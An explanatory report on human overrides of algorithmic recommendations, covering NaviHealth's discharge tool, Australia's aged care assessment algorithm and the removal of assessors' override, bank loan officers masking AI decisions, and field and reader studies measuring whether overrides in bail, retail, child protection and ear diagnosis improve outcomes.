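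Penn State reports that a later study by researchers at Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall, published in March 2026, found that mock jurors' views also depended on how AI fitted into the radiologist's workflow. A hospital may therefore influence its clinicians' legal exposure through how it arranges the work as well as which tool it buys.

All these experiments begin after something has gone wrong. In the chemotherapy story, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice turned out to have rejected good advice. If a doctor rejects bad advice and the patient recovers, the case will seldom reach a jury, so the experiments can't measure the legal benefit of a correct override. They also leave out lawyers, opposing experts and jury deliberations. Clinicians may not know how jurors think. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that liability affects doctors mainly indirectly, through hospital policies, professional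 guidance and insurers.

### Choosing not to find out

Some people avoid information that might give them a reason to object. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender making real $10,000 loans. An AI rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the recommendation and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both.

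The study had 2,512 participants, according to Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026). Chan recruited them online, and they were not professional lenders. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research, some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others could earn a dollar if the loan was repaid. Many could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating. The explanation might reveal that race or gender had affected the rating.

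The HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants who had the choice looked at the risk ratings, but only about 45% looked at the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on loan repayment were keener to see the ratings than those with a fixed bonus, but less keen to see the explanations. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. This suggests that people were avoiding what the explanations might reveal about race and gender, not just trying to read less.

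Participants were more likely to override the recommendation when the explanation showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem gives the increase as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies that overrides rose from roughly 18% to 26%. Most participants evidently still followed the recommendation after learning about the bias.

A loan officer may follow an AI's recommendation without reading the explanation because she suspects she might learn something awkward, and her bonus gives her a reason not to check. She does this even though she isn't convinced that the AI is fair and nobody has ordered her to follow it. Her employer's records would show no objection from her because she has avoided forming one.

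In a further part of the experiment, participants could pay a little to reduce someone else's bonus. According to Altiorem, they imposed 51% larger penalties on people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. So following a recommendation may also bring disapproval or penalties from other people, if they find out.

Chan's second experiment used a problem that didn't involve fairness. Participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. An explanation was now more valuable, because it would show whether the AI had misread the gap, but participants offered 25.6% less for it than before. When the researchers guided them through the reasoning, they offered 23.7% more. Staff who have information that a model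 lacks may therefore fail to ask for the evidence that would support an override.

### When overriding is worth the risk

A simple model shows how these pressures can combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any study. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong. Following bad advice would cost her personally an amount *F*, and a mistaken override would cost her *M*. Justifying an override takes effort *E*, whether or not she is right. She overrides only if

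*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *M* + *E*

which is the same as

*p* > (*M* + *E*) / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a staff member faces a penalty of 1 for following bad advice, because she can say that she did what the system recommended. The penalty for a mistaken override is 4, because the decision was hers alone, and the effort of writing a justification adds 0.5 to every override. Overriding is then better for her only if *p*, the probability that the recommendation is wrong, exceeds 4.5 / 5, or 0.9. If the two mistakes carried the same penalty and justification took no effort, *p* would only need to exceed 0.5.

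With the first set of costs, a worker who is 80% sure that the advice is wrong will still follow it. The customer or patient might want her to override it whenever she is more than 50% sure, but the model includes their losses only as far as she shares them, for example through guilt or a threat to her professional licence. Hart may have felt that harming the woman would be worse for him than an argument with the charge nurse.

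Automation bias makes a worker underestimate the probability, *p*, that a recommendation is wrong, so she sees no reason to override it. Pressure doesn't change her estimate, but it raises how high that estimate must be before she overrides. Chan's participants kept their estimates of *p* low by not looking at the explanation.

Under a target such as NaviHealth's, extra days also count against the case manager whether or not the patient needed them. This effectively increases *E*, the burden on her of every override. If *E* is greater than *F*, the threshold rises above 1 and she won't override even when she is certain. An employer who promised not to punish honest mistakes would reduce *M*, but this wouldn't help a case manager whose justified extensions still counted against her.

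Real workers don't calculate like this, and they may care about things that are hard to quantify, such as loyalty to a colleague. The model also depends on somebody discovering whether the worker was right. If nobody ever checks rejected insurance claims, she may face no consequences for following bad advice, and so have no selfish reason to override it.

### Why an employer might limit overrides

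An employer may have good reasons to make overriding harder. If staff can override a recommendation whenever they disagree, two patients in the same condition may receive different amounts of care because they have different case managers. NaviHealth's clinical staff grew considerably after UnitedHealth bought it, and Ross and Herman report that the company tried to standardise their training and their answers to coverage questions. Speed is another reason, and a sepsis protocol exists partly so that staff don't debate every alert while a patient gets worse.

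Overrides also cost money. For decades, nursing homes had kept some patients longer than necessary and billed Medicare for it. Patrick Conway, the executive who oversaw NaviHealth, argued that most people would rather be at home. A former case manager who supported the tool made the same point and added that patients at home have a lower risk of infection. In a 2022 paper, Conway and colleagues reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. If many of the extra days staff ask for are unnecessary, an employer who lets them extend stays freely will lose some of those savings without helping patients.

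This argument depends on the quality of the recommendations. NaviHealth has published no study of nH Predict's performance, and the savings figure, which came from company executives, does not show that patients left at the right time. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay also reflects family support and what patients can afford. If past patients went home early because they ran out of money, a tool that learns from their stays may recommend equally short stays for people who need longer ones. Keeping every case manager close to its predictions would then repeat the error across patients.

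In November 2023, NaviHealth relaxed some limits on its frontline reviewers and told them to use more discretion. Until then, they could not approve nursing-home rehabilitation for certain groups of patients, including most permanent residents of nursing homes, and had to send those requests to a physician. The company said an internal review had found that reviewers could handle more of these cases themselves, and denied that the change was a response to government scrutiny.

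## What happens when staff have no power to override?

A NaviHealth case manager who thought a predicted discharge date was wrong could at least argue for a later one. Some organisations don't let staff override a system's result at all. The Australian government has applied such a rule since November 2025 to the tool that sets older people's home care funding, and a large German bank applied one to loans. In both cases, staff still had to deal with the person affected.

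### From answers to a funding level

In Australia, an assessor visits or telephones an older person who has asked for subsidised care and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then classifies the person as ineligible for ongoing help at home, eligible for basic services under the Commonwealth Home Support Program, or eligible for a funding level in Support at Home, the programme for people with greater needs. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the Support at Home queue. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve care, then issues the decision.

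The IAT does not use machine learning. HelloCare (2025) reports that the department in charge insists it is a rule-based process, not AI, and the Australian National Audit Office also describes a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) explained the calculation in emails and briefing papers that it later released under freedom-of-information law. The algorithm first uses the answers to establish what the person can do, such as washing or dressing. It then considers how well existing help meets the person's needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

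Suppose two men both need help to shower, but one has a wife who helps him and the other lives alone. The second step may separate them even though the first did not. The legally binding Aged Care Rules 2025 set out these two steps, but do not specify the regression equations (statistical formulas) used in the third. One official wrote in October 2025 that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it.

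The order of the steps may put people with dementia at a disadvantage. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, argues that physical independence counts for too much at the start. A man with dementia may be able to work the shower but not notice that the water is scalding. If the algorithm treats him as independent, it may steer him towards a low level before it factors in his memory and judgement.

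The department built the classification with data from 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the data and noted that assessors had seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. This is a reason to check whether the algorithm underestimates dementia, though it doesn't prove that it does.

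Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data were good enough for a classification that would run alongside funding assessments without directly setting the funding. It thought a trial period like this was prudent. Its remit did not cover whether the system could replace a human decision-maker, but it called the possibility of keeping one "an important consideration". The review therefore can't support the later decision to make the result binding.

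Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* also argues that errors compound when the IAT combines its 11 validated questionnaires and tests, each of which has its own error rate. The errors might also partly cancel out, if some make a person look frailer and others make the same person look fitter. Studies of how well such assessments predict the services people go on to need would help show which happens, but the article notes a lack of them.

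### How the override disappeared

In May 2025, the department's guide let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare, and the tool had override buttons. Officials were reconsidering this by mid-October, about two weeks before the launch. In a 14 October email titled "Dot points on override", they noted that delegates must set funding levels by the criteria and methods in the Rules. On 19 October, another official warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue".

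The department scheduled its announcement of a revised assessment manual for 31 October, the day before the launch. Assessors could still override the outcome to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The department described this as a clarification in the draft announcement, but officials also prepared an answer to a question that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

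The override button stayed, but assessors lost permission to use it for the decision that mattered most to many of their clients. Anyone who pressed it still had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor its use from 1 November and to raise improper overrides with the assessors' employers as part of contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted.

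Officials justified the change on legal grounds, saying that section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and allows only the level the algorithm produces. The department blacked out its legal advice and internal deliberations, so the documents do not show who made the decision or whether anyone proposed rewriting the Rules to keep the override. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that other released emails show the department warning the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch. If so, the minister knew, but that would not mean he made the decision.

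In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao reports that the department admitted at Senate estimates, where senators question officials, that it had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override and had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The 2023 trial does not seem to contradict the second admission, because it collected answers for building a classification. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also later found that the trial had involved an earlier version of the tool and earlier legislation.

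The government may have wanted binding results all along, for consistency, or officials may have written the Rules without noticing that they contradicted the guide. A comment by the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, gives some support to the second explanation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department did not "understand key components of the legal framework it created".

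### The argument for a binding result

The government's main argument is consistency. The department says the algorithm gives people with similar needs the same funding, whichever assessor they see. Consistency is also a reason for insurers to limit overrides.

An assessor also sees only the person she is assessing, not the others waiting for support. According to the Inspector-General, 100,191 people had completed an assessment and were waiting for a Support at Home place on 31 March 2026. Families have much more reason to ask for a higher level than a lower one, so overrides would probably increase spending. If the budget is fixed, this would leave less for those still waiting.

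The government can also point out that assessors' judgement still affects the result, because they choose which clinical tests to use, interpret what people tell them and decide how to record it. If the algorithm makes a systematic error, the department can correct it for everyone at once, which is harder to do with thousands of separate human judgements.

According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Until it does, there is also a case for not letting every assessor set aside the result.

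These are serious arguments but, as with NaviHealth's tool, they depend on the algorithm being roughly right. Its treatment of dementia is one reason to doubt that it is. The Inspector-General also objects that the algorithm assigns a funding level without first working out which services a person needs and what they would cost. She points out that Australia trusts clinicians to make similar judgements elsewhere, including in Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

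The cost argument may also work in the other direction. The Inspector-General puts the annual cost to taxpayers at about A$123,000 for a person in residential care and A$30,000 for one at home. Suppose an override adds A$10,000 a year to someone's home care. If it keeps that person out of residential care for the year, the government spends A$40,000 instead of A$123,000 and saves A$83,000. If the person would have stayed at home anyway, the government loses A$10,000. The override breaks even when the probability *p* that it prevents a year in residential care satisfies

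*p* × 83,000 = (1 − *p*) × 10,000,

which gives a *p* of about 0.11, or one case in nine. The A$10,000 is only an illustration, and average costs may not apply to the people whose level is in dispute. Whether overrides would reach that threshold depends on how well assessors pick out the people at risk, and nobody has tested this in the IAT.

### What assessors and families did instead

Assessors, families and advocacy groups made hundreds of complaints about an aged care tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Frontline workers told the same outlet that the tool was opaque and diminished their professional judgement. These reports don't show how many assessors objected, or what the others did when they disagreed with a result.

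Older people can ask the department to review a decision. Liao reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of them. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These add up to 541, so the outcomes of the other 65 finalised requests are missing.

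Of the decisions the department either confirmed or changed, it changed 59%. As with the appeals in the Lokken case against UnitedHealth, this isn't the error rate for all decisions. The figures also don't separate faults in the algorithm from mistakes in the answers. If an assessor recorded that a woman could dress herself when she couldn't, a correct algorithm would still give the wrong level.

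The small number of requests also does not show that most results were right. The 989 requests are a tiny share of a normal year's work, since assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. But many of the people concerned are frail, and some have dementia. The Inspector-General argues that relying on people to complain puts an undue burden on those least able to do it.

The complaints concerned waiting times as well as money. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Rae said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". In June 2026, after repeated cases in which the tool had not rated rapid decline as urgent, the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. The pathway helped those patients but gave assessors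 no new power over other cases.

### Attempts to restore the override

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result on clinical grounds. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they thought the result was wrong. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 with support from several parties. The House of Representatives must also pass it before it can become law, but according to the petition, the government is blocking it there.

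Rae announced an alternative on the day of the Senate vote. Organisations that employ assessors would be able to refer a case to the Secretary, the department's most senior official, if the tool had not captured a person's needs. This pathway needed legislation, though some coverage treated it as already in place. In October, the government expected a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

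The table sets out what each route allows.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override button | Assessor | Recommendations for residential care and certain short-term services | The level of ongoing home support |
| Correction | Assessment delegate, within 42 days | A decision that rests on an error in the assessment | A result the assessor disputes although the answers are accurate |
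| Review | Older person or registered supporter, within 28 days | The funding decision | The assessor's lack of authority to change it |
| Escalation (planned) | Assessment organisation | Complex or exceptional cases, once the Secretary has considered them | The assessor's lack of authority to change the result |

The government has not explained in detail how the Secretary would decide an escalated case. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan "a sensible approach" but wanted more clarity about appeals. In her July submission, the Inspector-General said that the plan fell well short of a human override, and that she could not tell whether the government even accepted the principle. She recommended that, by 31 December 2026, clinical assessors have the power to override inappropriate results.

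A central escalation route addresses part of the government's concern about consistency, because one office would see all the disputed cases, but it could be slow. The median time from application to the start of ongoing Support at Home services was already 347 days, according to a report the department published in April 2026.

The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October 2026. When he opened his investigation in April, critics objected that he was examining complaints about the tool but not the tool itself. In the report he went beyond the complaints, finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably and saying the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent about it. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to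 reproduce the results.

He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which an automated system wrongly calculated people's debts to the government. One called for plain-language explanations, public access to the rules and a way to seek review. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

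The Ombudsman recommended that the law allow delegates to substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He did not test how often the algorithm's results were clinically wrong. His case for an override therefore rests on the lack of safeguards, and the algorithm may be right more often than the assessors who would override it.

At the end of November, Yesil (2026) reported in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee's interim report had called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. The department noted the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to the escalation route. The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

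### Explaining someone else's decision

At the German bank, a predictive AI system approved or rejected loans without any human decision. Loan officers could not override the system, but they had to tell customers the result and justify it. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports on a study that followed the bank from 2019 to 2025.

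The system gave officers a few bullet points with the rules behind a rejection. Many officers couldn't make sense of them, because the reasons differed so much from the standards they had learned. In one example, the stated reason was an "unstable financial situation", although the customer had a steady income and no open loans.

Officers hid the AI's role from customers and gave ordinary banking reasons for its decisions, such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits because of inflation, even when the decisions were not based on those reasons. They were reluctant to admit that they didn't understand the decisions either, because customers expected them to be experts.

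The researchers call this "masking". The bank still refuses the loan, so masking is neither an override nor a workaround. Officers did it to protect their standing and keep the customer's trust, but it often failed. Customers left confused when an explanation didn't fit their finances. Several told the researchers they noticed the officer was unsure when they asked follow-up questions, and some customers moved to a competitor.

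The article doesn't report how many officers masked decisions or how many customers left. People refused a loan have a reason to try another bank however well the officer explains the refusal. The customers' accounts of hesitant answers suggest that masking made matters worse, but the study can't show how many would have stayed if the officers had been candid.

False reasons can also do harm after the meeting. A customer who is told her credit history is weak may spend a year improving it when the system rejected her for something else. If she complains, she will dispute her credit history, so the people who maintain the model may never learn that the rule it actually applied looks wrong.

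The power to override might not have stopped the masking. An officer who can't understand a rejection has little basis for overturning it, and would still have to explain the rejections she let stand. Clearer reasons from the system, or permission to admit that a computer had made the decision, might have helped more. The same researchers studied recruiters at a consumer goods company who enthusiastically adopted an AI selection tool. Across their cases, the researchers found that employees' responses depended largely on whom they answered to and whom they had to convince.

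### Where the discretion went

The bank took the lending decision away from its loan officers, and the researchers do not describe officers finding a way to get a rejected customer a loan. But officers still controlled how the decision was explained, and they used that control to tell customers things that weren't true.

Australian assessors kept more discretion. They still help prepare the person's support plan within the limits of the funding level, and their answers in the assessment determine that level. Like a court officer filling in a risk questionnaire, an assessor can sometimes choose between two defensible answers. For example, she might record that the man with dementia needs help to shower because someone has to watch him, even though he can physically manage alone.

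That may be good assessment. It becomes a workaround if she exaggerates his difficulties to reach a level she has already chosen, much as some nurses change the timing of their notes to avoid a flag. The department's monitoring of the override button would not detect it, because she never presses the button. No published evidence shows how often assessors do this. The rule against overriding gives them a motive, but many may record exactly what they see and leave the family to ask for a review.

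Some of the discretion also moved to the people who designed the system. Open Forum explains that experts scored how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. Experts can disagree about that as much as assessors can, but their judgements now apply to every applicant, and families can't question them in person.

Disagreements that an assessor might once have settled during the visit now become requests for review, complaints to the Ombudsman and debates in the Senate. The department could use these to find faults in the algorithm, but according to Social Mag, the Ombudsman found that the department had made too little use of complaints for this purpose.

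Publishing the algorithm may make it easier for assessors to use their discretion over data entry. Outside experts need the rules to check the results, but an assessor who knows the rules can also work backwards from the level she wants. The department could look for this by comparing answers from before and after 6 October 2026. If many more people began to score just above the threshold for a higher level, some assessors would probably be adjusting answers to override the algorithm.

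## Are staff right when they override?

The case for letting Australia's aged care assessors change a funding level depends partly on how often they would be right, which nobody has measured. Researchers have studied the quality of overrides in other work, including bail hearings, shop stocking, child protection and the diagnosis of ear disease. Overrides made results worse on average in some of these settings and better in others.

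### The missing outcome

To judge an override, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the staff member had followed the recommendation, but the override often prevents anyone from finding out. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing ten defendants before trial, and a judge releases eight and detains two. Two of the eight then miss a court date or are arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. The table shows what the judge's two overrides might have achieved.

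| If released, the two detained defendants would have included | Misconduct if she had released all ten | Effect of her overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Two who committed misconduct | 4 of 10 | Prevented two cases |
| One who committed misconduct | 3 of 10 | Prevented one case and detained one person needlessly |
| None who committed misconduct | 2 of 10 | Detained two people needlessly |

The court's records are identical in every row, with eight releases, two cases of misconduct and two people in jail. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases get a "label", or known outcome.

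If the judge instead releases a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining, the court will learn whether he returned to court. Records can therefore reveal a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention, and a judge who looks only at her visible mistakes will tend to become harsher.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, faced this problem in studying 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. They first tried two extreme assumptions: that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and that every one would have committed misconduct. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

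The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Which judge a defendant faced was close to random among people whom police had arrested at the same time and place, so different judges saw similar groups but released different shares of them. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and the figure is 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group, including the people whom most judges would have detained. (These numbers are invented, and the real calculation used many judges and many score thresholds.)

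A fair comparison must also allow for strictness. A judge who jails nearly everyone will see little misconduct among the few she releases, even if she is bad at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore calculated, for each judge,

Δ = *M*<sub>judge</sub> − *M*<sub>algorithm</sub>

where *M*<sub>judge</sub> is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released. *M*<sub>algorithm</sub> is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. If Δ is above zero, her overrides made her decisions less accurate overall.

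### Overrides that did harm on average

The bail algorithm was a points system based on facts such as a defendant's age and previous convictions, much simpler than most machine-learning models. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

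About 90% of the judges in this court did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random choices. The remaining 10% did better, so a person and an algorithm together can beat the algorithm alone.

The judges had little chance to learn anything useful about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Longer questioning might have improved their decisions or just given them more irrelevant impressions.

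The comparison also assumes that judges were trying only to limit misconduct, as the law required. A judge who cared most about violent crime might look unskilled if she tolerated missed court dates. The researchers checked this by counting different kinds of misconduct separately and found similar results. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the work in 2025.

Retailers can test overrides more directly than courts can, because a company may ignore its buyers' decisions in some shops and see what happens. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a US chain of replacement car parts stores whose software used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag products that a store should stop stocking. Buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products, according to *In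 an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), published by George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer.

For 12 months, the chain followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit. The researchers could measure both outcomes by comparing stores that kept a doubtful product with similar stores that removed it.

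Buyers and judges may override a system because they think they have noticed something it missed. A field study at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, suggests that staff can become more confident of this when they can see how a system works. DeStefano and colleagues studied Tapestry's allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown describes the study's design in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, written for MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works.

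Allocators received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, for half of the decisions, and from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays for the other half. They overruled the simple formula more often. In interviews, they told stories linking the formula's inputs to its results. An allocator who knows that the formula uses only three weeks of sales might, for instance, blame a low figure on bad weather and send more handbags than it recommends.

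Where the two systems performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue. But staff knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. The researchers thought this reassurance and the model's obscurity worked together, so the study doesn't show that explaining a system alone causes bad overrides. Hiding how a model works would be a poor remedy, since staff might accept its mistakes as readily as its good recommendations.

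### When staff know more than the system

The car-parts buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products in the growth stage, which had recently come onto the market. Their overrides lost money on mature and declining products, and because most car parts fall into those groups, they lost money overall.

According to George Mason University, the difference comes from the information available to the buyers and to the software. A new part has little sales history on which the software can base a forecast. But the manufacturer learns early which parts fail, because owners of cars under warranty usually get replacements through dealers, who buy them from the manufacturer. Buyers heard about these failures in conversation with suppliers, while the software had no access to that information. A supplier's tip would add much less for an old part with years of sales data.

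On average, the chain would do better by banning all overrides than by allowing them all. But it could keep most of the benefit of both policies by letting buyers override recommendations only for new products.

A later trial used buyers' knowledge differently. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested letting merchants at a spare-parts chain change the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which still decided the stock. This raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software. The company had invited merchants to make these changes, so they were not workarounds.

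The two trials can't establish that staff should correct a system's inputs and leave its outputs alone, because they involved different decisions and neither compared the two methods directly. The later trial also found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits. If running out of a part loses a £50 sale and storing an unsold one costs £2, a merchant who always forecasts slightly too high may earn the company more than the software does, despite being less accurate.

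Child-protection workers often have important information that a risk score leaves out. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They visit about 30% of the families. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020.

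The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with a technique that drops less useful inputs. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. The tool did not use the new allegation, so a child with no history might get a low score even if the caller had described clear sexual abuse, which state law required the county to investigate. Another child might get a high score because of old reports even if the new one described nothing the law counted as abuse. The county trained its workers with examples like these before the trial.

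The researchers randomly assigned families to two groups, and the teams could see the score for only one group. Workers did not have to look at the score or follow it, though their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also averaged 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of hospital visits associated with abuse or neglect, a small difference (*p* = 0.046, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance). Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so this outcome avoids much of the selective-labels problem.

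The teams did not achieve this by investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. The tool estimated how much danger a child was in, and Grimon and Mills suggest that workers also considered how much another investigation would help. If a family already has regular contact with social workers, another investigation may change little, however high the score. The teams' notes suggest that seeing the score led workers to pay more attention to recent changes in the family, perhaps because they spent less time searching for its history.

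This trial tested the value of a score that workers were free to ignore. No teams were required to follow it, because that would have been unlawful and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how a rule based only on the score would have performed, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the rule would have. That conclusion depends on more assumptions than the trial's main result does. The researchers also advise caution about their findings for Black children, who made up only about 4% of the sample.

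### Catching a faulty score

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score that was sometimes plainly wrong. Since August 2016, call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. Its models, trained on past reports, predict whether a child will enter foster care and whether someone will report the family again. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also carry a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a screener can still decline to investigate them if a supervisor approves.

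Some time after the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries were returning zeros for some facts about families, such as parts of their history, and that the tool was using those zeros to calculate scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports, up to December 2017, on which screeners had a real choice.

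Screeners paid attention to the tool. After its launch, the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory group. But screeners did not follow every score. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool showed as mandatory, and only 57% of those it showed as mandatory by mistake.

Screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If the correct score put a case in the mandatory group, they were about as likely to investigate it even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

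This is good evidence that people can catch a computer's mistakes, with two qualifications. The researchers judged the screeners mainly against the tool's own corrected score. Screeners who matched that score had spotted faulty data but had not shown that they could beat the tool when it worked properly. Screeners also corrected only some of the errors, since they still investigated more than half of the families wrongly given the mandatory label.

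Investigators' findings provide a separate check. Among cases investigated after screeners saw a score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose reports the screeners rejected, so the data can't show how many of them also needed help.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners caught these errors because the zeros affected the score but not the family's original records, which screeners could still look up in the county's data system. These screeners had also learned to make decisions before the tool existed. Someone who joined later and had always started with the score might check the records less carefully, but the study could not test this.

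Researchers have also asked whether the screeners' discretion was fair. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that screeners' decisions in Allegheny County produced a smaller gap between investigation rates for Black and white children than the tool alone would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's launch and found little change in racial disparity. Both findings can be true, because the tool alone might have widened the gap while screeners' overrides kept it roughly where it was. Screeners could also narrow the gap by investigating the wrong families in more equal proportions, so a smaller gap does not show that each decision was right.

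### A test with known answers

Medical researchers often avoid the problem of missing outcomes with a reader study, in which clinicians assess stored images that already have agreed diagnoses. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees at a hospital in Seoul to diagnose 100 images. The main task was to decide whether each image showed one of two middle ear diseases or neither. Three months later, the clinicians reassessed the same images with a machine-learning model's answers beside them.

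The clinicians made 1,300 assessments in each round. In 499 of them, the first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The table shows what happened in those cases when the clinicians saw the AI's answer.

| Clinicians | First diagnosis differed | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct after accepting | Correct after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 76 | 65.8% | 96.0% | 42.3% (11 of 26) |
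| 5 senior residents | 187 | 84.0% | 96.8% | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| 5 junior residents | 236 | 79.7% | 95.2% | 16.7% (8 of 48) |
| All | 499 | 79.2% | 95.9% | 31.7% (33 of 104) |

The 95.9% and 31.7% figures are for different images, and clinicians may have rejected the AI's answer more often on the hard ones. A better comparison is between their actual results and what would have happened if they had accepted every answer. The AI was wrong on five of the 100 images, so the 13 clinicians saw 65 wrong answers in total. They accepted 16 of those and replaced 33 with the correct answer. That leaves at most 16 wrong AI answers among the other 71 rejections, so the AI was right in at least 55 of them.

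The clinicians reached the correct diagnosis in 412 of the 499 disagreements. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have made them correct in at least 434. They would have lost 33 good rejections but avoided a larger number of bad ones. In this test, as in the bail court, people would have done better on average without the power to disagree.

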